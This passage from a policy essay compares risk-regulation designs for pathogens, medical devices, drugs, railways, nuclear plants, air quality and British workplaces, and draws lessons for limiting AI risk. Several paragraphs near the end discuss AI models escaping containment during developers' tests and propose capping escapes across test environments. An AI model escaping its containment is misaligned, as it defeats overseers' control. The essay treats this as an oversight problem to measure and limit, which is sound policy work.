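Eighteen NIH projects were identified as potentially affected by the 2014 pause. The pause exempted tests on natural viruses unless researchers expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the new framework did not count natural pathogens as "enhanced", even if they could cause a pandemic.

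A rule based on a virus's predicted properties can cover viruses that nobody thought to list, but someone has to make the prediction before the experiment, usually the researcher who wants to do it. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus for being clearer than the old guidance, but regretted how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

That policy had barely any time to work before President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asked for a replacement policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came more than a year later, dated July 20, 2026, and describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

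The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven effects, if the research could also seriously harm society. The effects include making an agent more contagious, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one, which would cover the 1918 virus. Most of the effects are judged by comparing the modified agent with the original. The serious-harm condition is closer to an absolute threshold, although it has no number. One example of serious harm is a surge of patients that impairs the health system.

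An independent review body checks projects that might meet the definition to confirm that they don't. Researchers still classify their own projects first, but the body may audit up to 25% of their "not dangerous" declarations each year. There is no exception for researchers who argue that a foreign laboratory would do the same experiment anyway.

The policy's ban has limits. A footnote says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society. The ban applies only to federally funded research, and the government says it needs further legislation to stop all such research. Purely computational work, including using AI to design organisms, is generally still allowed, though a group of agencies will monitor it.

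In late 2026, the 2025 suspension is still the most important rule for projects already under suspicion. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps these projects paused until NIH issues its own guidance and the review body exists. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline either passed in mid-November or falls in mid-January. As of early December, NIH doesn't appear to have published its guidance. Separate regulations for a fixed list of dangerous agents and toxins remain in force.

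The ban also has drawbacks. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

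### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

In this dispute, the comparison was most useful for deciding which experiments deserved attention, and the absolute estimate for asking whether anyone should do them at all. But the estimate was too uncertain to settle that question, and none of these rules set a numerical limit on the chance of a pandemic. Officials instead relied on descriptions of dangerous results, much as AI developers rely on capability thresholds.

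The choice between judging marginal risk and absolute risk matters more for AI than for biology. If a modified virus exists in only one laboratory, nobody can catch or steal it elsewhere, so nearly all its risk is marginal unless nature or another laboratory produces something similar. An AI developer often has several rivals with similar models, so its marginal risk may be much smaller than its absolute risk.

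The baseline for comparison also changes faster in AI than in biology. Wild flu viruses change, but they don't become more dangerous every season, so a comparison with them is fairly stable. The best available AI model can improve within months, and each time it does, a comparison with it allows more risk.

Funding gives governments less control over AI than over pathogen research. The US government pays for much of the research on dangerous pathogens and can stop a project by withholding the money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a similar funding ban would not affect most of it.

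AI developers can run more than 100,000 tests in a few months and count the escapes, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby had data on four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. But they could use past flu pandemics to estimate how many people a new strain might infect. No AI catastrophe has happened on that scale, so an AI developer could know fairly well how often its containment fails and still have little idea how much harm the worst failure would do.

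## How have safety regulators combined comparisons with fixed limits?

Regulators of medical devices, drugs and railways often compare a new product with an existing one without capping the total risk. Safety can then decline in small steps, as seems to have happened with some artificial hips. Regulators of nuclear plants, air quality and British workplaces also set numerical limits, which the pathogen rules lack. These regulators can measure or model the risks they limit, but nobody can yet do this well for AI.

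### Medical devices and their ancestors

Before 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed few medical devices before they went on sale. A law passed that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. Congress intended makers of the riskiest devices, in Class III, to provide evidence that each one was safe and effective. Makers of moderate-risk devices could use a shorter route called 510(k).

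To get a device through 510(k), a manufacturer must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions about safety. This is a marginal test with no allowance for added risk, and the manufacturer proposes which predicate serves as the baseline.

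Once the FDA clears a device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate, which creates chains of comparison. Many of these chains lead back to devices from before 1976, which the FDA sorted into classes without assessing the safety of each one. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 later devices back to Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976. Ten other meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public records contained no clinical data on any of the eleven.

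Each comparison can miss a small loss of safety. If every new device were 3% more likely to fail than its predicate, few studies would detect the difference, but the tenth generation would be about 34% more likely to fail than the original. Designs can also drift away from the original. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the FDA has let manufacturers interpret "intended use" loosely, and has cleared heavily altered or even novel devices as equivalent to old ones.

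### The hip with 95 ancestors

The best-known case is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. It was a Class III device, but the FDA had not finished moving such devices to the full approval process, so DePuy could still use the 510(k) process. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traces the hip's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades.

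The FDA cleared the hip in July 2008 without a clinical study. It had gone on sale earlier in other countries. By 2010, British records showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that year. Rising and colleagues report that more than 500,000 Americans have received metal-on-metal hips of various makes, most of them between 2003 and 2010.

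Doctors had stopped using some older predicates (the devices that new ones are compared with) because they performed badly. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* points out that a manufacturer can even cite a recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 44% had a predicate with such a recall. Devices based on a predicate with a serious recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

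*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices and includes less serious recalls. Of these devices, 11.4% were recalled. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls in total were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none, but fewer than 1% of devices had predicates with that many. Neither study proves that a bad predicate causes a bad device, because some kinds of device are harder to make safe than others.

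### The case for keeping 510(k)

At the FDA's request, the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, reviewed 510(k) in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The institute concluded that 510(k) can't become a test of safety and effectiveness while its standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended replacing 510(k) once the FDA has enough information to design a new system. But it said there was no public health crisis, and that doctors' long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them.

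The device industry's main lobbying group called the report "a disservice to patients and the public health", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. The group's president objected that the proposal would abandon efforts to fix serious problems in how the FDA ran the existing system, and would replace that system with an untested one that nobody had yet specified.

Recall rates give the defenders some support. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimates that 12.6% of 510(k) devices are recalled within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices that went through full approval. The gap suggests that most 510(k) devices are not especially dangerous, though it doesn't show that full approval makes devices less safe, because the riskiest devices go through full approval. 510(k) devices also had fewer serious recalls per device than fully approved ones between 2005 and 2009. They accounted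 for 80 of the 113 most serious recalls, a figure from *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* that critics sometimes cite, but they outnumber fully approved devices by about 30 to one.

*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 6.2% of 3,194 devices, and the most serious kind of recall for only 0.3%. A recall depends on someone noticing a problem, so a low rate may partly reflect poor monitoring. The Institute of Medicine found that the available data on devices already in use were too weak to show how safe the devices were.

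Full approval has limits too. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study of 193 high-risk devices with full approval, which found that most features of the devices and their trials did not predict later recalls. The researchers concluded that regulators also need to watch devices closely after they go on sale.

In 2016, the FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal hip implants. In 2019, it began letting makers of some well-understood devices show that the devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing them directly with a predicate. This moves part of the system from a marginal test towards an absolute one.

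The FDA also considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but dropped the focus on age. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that an old implant may have years of safety data, while a recent predicate may be better for software. It recommends predicates that perform at least as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA listed it as "under construction" in its plans for the 2026 financial year. Even in final form, it would not bind manufacturers.

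### Drugs that may be slightly worse

Drug regulators face a similar problem. If a good treatment exists, it can be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers may instead run a "non-inferiority" trial, which aims to show that a new drug isn't worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. A slightly weaker drug may still be worth having if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. But if each new drug becomes the one the next is compared with, the losses in effectiveness can add up, a problem statisticians call biocreep.

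Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients, a placebo cures 40%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. A second drug could cure 70%, a third 60%, a fourth 50% and a fifth 40%. The fifth would be no better than the placebo, although each drug was within the margin of the one before it.

Good trials make this extreme case very unlikely, because the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie within the margin. A drug that was truly 10 points worse would pass only about 2.5% of the time, so the chance of four such passes in a row is about one in 2.5 million. A drug that was truly 5 points worse would pass more often, about 37% of the time in a trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time.

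Biocreep does not seem to be common. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, a 2010 analysis of 170 trials by Soonawala and colleagues, found that the new treatments were on average about as effective as the old ones. Effectiveness could still have declined in one group of drugs, since this result is an average.

The FDA's guidance limits the margin according to how much better the comparator is than a placebo. A regulator might require a new drug to keep at least half of this advantage. In the example, the original drug has a 40-point advantage, so every later drug would have to cure at least 60% of patients. This rule prevents biocreep only if the regulator always applies it to the original drug. If the regulator applied it to the latest drug instead, the advantage could halve each time, from 40 points to 20, then 10, then 5.

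### A railway rule that can raise standards

A moving baseline can also make things safer. French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones.

Suppose the best comparable metro line has two deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, and a new line achieves 1.5. The next line then has to match 1.5, so a line with 1.6 would fail, even though it would have passed a few years earlier. Safety can therefore keep improving, as long as engineers keep building safer systems and regulators use the best one as the reference.

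GAMAB differs from 510(k) mainly in its comparator. Under 510(k), a device manufacturer can pick almost any legal predicate, including a mediocre one, whereas Williams and colleagues describe GAMAB as a comparison with "the existing state of the art". They contrast this with AI companies comparing themselves to careless rivals, and find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

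The word "globally" allows trade-offs. A driverless train removes the risk of driver error but adds a risk of software faults, and it passes if the total risk is no higher. Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar principle in general risk standards, under which a new risk can be acceptable if other risks fall by at least as much. But the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the new risk, for example if a change made passengers safer and track workers less safe.

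GAMAB has no fixed limit, so if existing railways are dangerous, an equally dangerous new one will pass. It also needs a comparable system with a reliable accident record, which a completely new technology won't have. European Union rules on major railway changes partly address these problems by requiring engineers who justify a change by comparison to use a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The rules also allow engineers to estimate the risk explicitly. For technical failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the limit can then be one in a billion per operating hour.

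Rail travel in Europe has become much safer over the past few decades. It is hard to say how much GAMAB contributed, because better signals and fewer level crossings would have reduced accidents even without it.

### A nuclear limit that depends on the plant's total

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits both the size of an increase in risk and the total risk. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes this approach. A plant's owner can use the guide to justify a change to the terms of the plant's licence, such as testing a pump less often.

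The owner first models how accidents could happen. Engineers list events that could start an accident, such as a loss of power, and estimate how often each would occur and how likely the safety systems are to fail. They add up the results to get the core-damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the reactor's fuel. The NRC's response to a proposed increase in this frequency depends on the size of the increase.

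| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | Considers the change without requiring a figure for the total. If the total may be well above 1 in 10,000, the owner should focus on reducing it |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵) | Considers the change only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
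| More than 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | Does not normally consider the change |

Suppose a plant's owner wants to test a pump less often, keep a backup generator out of service longer for repairs, and remove a backup cooling system. The next table shows how the NRC would treat each proposal on its own, at a fairly safe plant with a core-damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and at a riskier one with 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. All the figures are invented.

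| Proposal | Increase | At the safer plant | At the riskier plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the pump less often | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Considers it | Can consider it, but wants the owner to look for reductions |
| Keep the generator out of service for longer | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Considers it, because the total is below 10⁻⁴ | Does not consider it |
| Remove the cooling system | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it | Does not normally consider it |

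Removing the cooling system would leave the safer plant at 6 × 10⁻⁵, still below 10⁻⁴, but the NRC would normally reject the change because the increase is too large. This limit on increases stops a plant from using up its whole safety margin in one step. With the generator proposal, the plant's total risk decides the outcome, so the same increase is acceptable at one plant and unacceptable at the other.

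Besides meeting these figures, the owner must meet separate limits, ten times stricter, on large early releases of radioactive material. The plant must keep several independent layers of protection, and the owner must monitor the effects of the change. The NRC treats the numbers as a guide, not as exact boundaries.

### How the NRC tracks cumulative changes

The owner's risk model must include the effects of earlier changes, so if the safer plant's owner makes the generator change, the next application starts from a total of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. As the total approaches 10⁻⁴, the owner has less room for increases in the middle band. By contrast, a 510(k) manufacturer's baseline resets with each new predicate.

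An owner could still try to split a large change. If it removed the cooling system in four stages, each adding 5 × 10⁻⁶, every stage would fall in the middle band. The NRC therefore also looks at the cumulative effect of past changes and the trend in the plant's risk. When an owner submits several changes together, the NRC does not want many small reductions to offset one large increase.

The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk while still protecting the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. A plant's owner must justify the methods and data behind its estimate. The NRC can check the results against its own risk models, which cover every operating US plant.

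The limits apply to each reactor, not to the whole country. If about 95 reactors each had a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in 20 years would be about 17%. Most such accidents would probably not release much radiation, because a containment building surrounds the reactor.

Fixed limits also depend on the regulator enforcing them. In late 2001, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection for cracks by several weeks. In early 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Congress's auditor later found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of the delay, though even the NRC's estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

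### Clean air and the fixed increment

US clean-air law combines a ceiling on pollution with a limit on how far pollution can rise above a baseline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national ceilings for common pollutants. If these were the only limits, factories could raise pollution in clean regions up to the ceiling. So in 1977, Congress also limited how far pollution could rise in areas that already met the national ceilings. Regulators call the permitted rise an increment.

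For nitrogen dioxide, the ceiling is a yearly average of 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The increment is 25 micrograms in most areas and 2.5 in many national parks. The baseline is roughly the level of pollution when a company first applied to build a large new source in the area after the rules' cutoff date of February 1988, and it stays fixed from then on.

In an ordinary area with a baseline of 40 micrograms, pollution can rise to 65, so the increment protects cleaner areas from rising all the way to the ceiling of 100. Where the baseline is 90, pollution can rise only to 100, because the ceiling still applies and protects people in dirtier areas.

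Regulators add up the increases from different companies. Suppose a power station adds 15 micrograms to the cleaner area, and a cement works would add 12. Each fits within the increment of 25 on its own, but together they would add 27, so the cement works can't get a permit. If an older factory cut its contribution by 5 micrograms, the net increase would be 22 and the cement works could go ahead. Every applicant also has to use a computer model to show that it will meet the limits, and install the best available pollution controls.

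This prevents drift but creates other problems. The power station used more than half of the increment because it came first, so companies have a reason to apply early. Plants that already existed in the 1970s mostly avoided the permit rules unless they made major changes, so some owners were encouraged to keep old, dirty plants running. A similar exemption for AI models already on the market could favour the companies that released them.

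Regulators have also let applicants skip the full calculation if their contribution is very small. For nitrogen dioxide, the usual cut-off is 1 microgram, so 30 small sources could together exceed the 25-microgram increment. In 2013, a federal appeals court struck down a similar rule for fine particles. The EPA had conceded that the rule left permit authorities too little discretion to require a full calculation when one was needed.

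The EPA reports that combined emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew. Cleaner cars and rules for existing factories explain much of the drop, so the figure doesn't show how well the increments worked.

### British limits and the duty to do better

British safety regulators use two limits and a duty that applies between them. The Health and Safety Executive set out the usual figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below about 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, an employer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

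The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case about a miner's death, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Employers must therefore take even precautions that cost somewhat more than they are worth.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new valve would halve this risk for 20 years, preventing 0.5 deaths on average (1,000 × 0.000025 × 20). If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. If costs become grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the owner must buy the valve at any price up to £3 million. There is no official multiple, but regulators generally expect a higher one when the risk is closer to the upper limit.

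ALARP is also a form of marginal reasoning, because it depends on how much one precaution would reduce the risk. But it can only lower the risk, while AI companies often use marginal arguments to justify raising it or skipping a precaution. Under ALARP, the plant's owner also can't refuse to buy the valve just because a competitor's plant is more dangerous.

If prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. It can't simply point out that the risk is below the upper limit.

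A limit on each person's risk can miss rare disasters that would kill many people at once. The Health and Safety Executive therefore suggested a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 per year on the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site.

In 1974, when Britain passed its main safety law, about 650 employees died in accidents at work. Recently, fewer than 150 workers have died each year, partly because mining and heavy industry have declined. Critics say ALARP can be expensive because companies may keep adding precautions to avoid a dispute with the regulator. A 2025 review of nuclear regulation for the British government made this complaint.

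### Comparing the design choices

| Rule | Who chooses the baseline? | Does the baseline move? | Do increases count towards a total? | Who has to prove the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The manufacturer, with the FDA's agreement | Yes, with each new device | No | The manufacturer, but only that the device is equivalent |
| Non-inferiority trials | The drug company, with the regulator's agreement | It can, with each new drug | Only if the regulator keeps an original comparator | The drug company |
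| GAMAB | The developer, from comparable systems | Yes, ideally towards greater safety | No, but each system must pass as a whole | The developer of the new system |
| Guide 1.174 | The NRC, which uses the plant's current risk | Yes, but the limit on the total is fixed | Yes, for each plant | The plant's owner |
| Clean-air increments | The law | No | Yes, across an area | The applicant |
| British limits | No baseline for the limits; ALARP compares each precaution with doing without it | The limits are fixed | Yes, for the risks from a site | The employer |

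A moving baseline can avoid drift. If regulators choose the reference well, GAMAB's baseline moves only towards safer systems. The NRC's baseline can move in either direction, but a limit on total risk stops larger increases from accumulating indefinitely. The most worrying combination is a moving baseline that the applicant can choose and no limit on total risk. This describes both 510(k) and an AI developer who compares each new model with a competitor's latest release.

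### What AI lacks

AI developers mostly choose their own baselines. A government could set one at a fixed date, as clean-air law does, but for a past date, it would have to estimate the risk. Nobody measured the overall risk of AI-assisted attacks in 2023, for example, and trials that bar participants from using AI tools can't fully recreate that year's conditions. Governments could make future comparisons easier by preserving today's models and measuring now what people can do with them.

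Adding up increases requires a common unit. Clean-air regulators use micrograms, and the NRC uses accidents per reactor-year. AI companies report test scores, ratings such as "low", and comparisons with different models, which can't be added up. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that developers tend to judge each type of risk separately, with no agreed way to decide whether a model's combined risk is acceptable.

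Even with a common unit, some AI risks would not add up like pollution. If two developers release equally capable models, an attacker may do no better with both than with one. The risk of such misuse depends mainly on the most dangerous model attackers can get, so a ceiling on what any available model can do makes more sense than an increment developers share. Accidents during testing do add up, so a shared increment would work better for them.

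The most serious gap is that nobody has measured the total risk from AI. The NRC's estimates draw on decades of records about how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and clean-air regulators can check their models against air measurements. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes or can measure the chance of one directly. Developers could therefore meet a precise-looking limit, such as 1 in 10,000 per year, on paper by changing a few uncertain assumptions.

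Regulators could, for example, run a yearly trial to measure what share of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with the best publicly available AI tools. Suppose the share was 5% with the tools of 2023. Regulators might allow it to rise by 10 percentage points from that level and set a separate ceiling of 20%. A model that raised the share to 12% would pass, but a later one that raised it to 16% would fail, even if it added only 4 points to what was already possible. The trial would leave out skilled attackers and most of the obstacles to a real attack, so the result would be a warning sign, not an estimate of total risk.

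A limit on total risk also needs a regulator who can monitor every developer and stop any of them. The NRC licenses every commercial reactor in the United States, and no one can copy a reactor and run it abroad. But people can copy open-weight models abroad immediately, and no regulator can recall them. The AI laws of the EU and California don't limit the combined risk from all developers. Dividing the remaining allowable risk among developers would raise the same problems as the industry-wide budget discussed earlier.

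The burden of proof is easier to change. Under each rule in the table, a company that wants to go ahead must make at least part of the case, and a regulator or court can reject it, just as the US government can reject an exporter's claim of foreign availability. AI developers, by contrast, usually judge their own marginal arguments. Until a regulator takes over that role, a developer could at least apply the confidence-interval check described earlier, which works like the standard in drug trials.

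Developers could also copy much of Guide 1.174 for their own test environments without waiting for a law or an agreement with rivals. A developer could set a limit on escapes across all its tests, estimate how much each proposed loosening of controls would add to the risk of escape, and count earlier changes towards the total. The estimates would be rough at first but would improve as the developer ran more tests and recorded more near misses.
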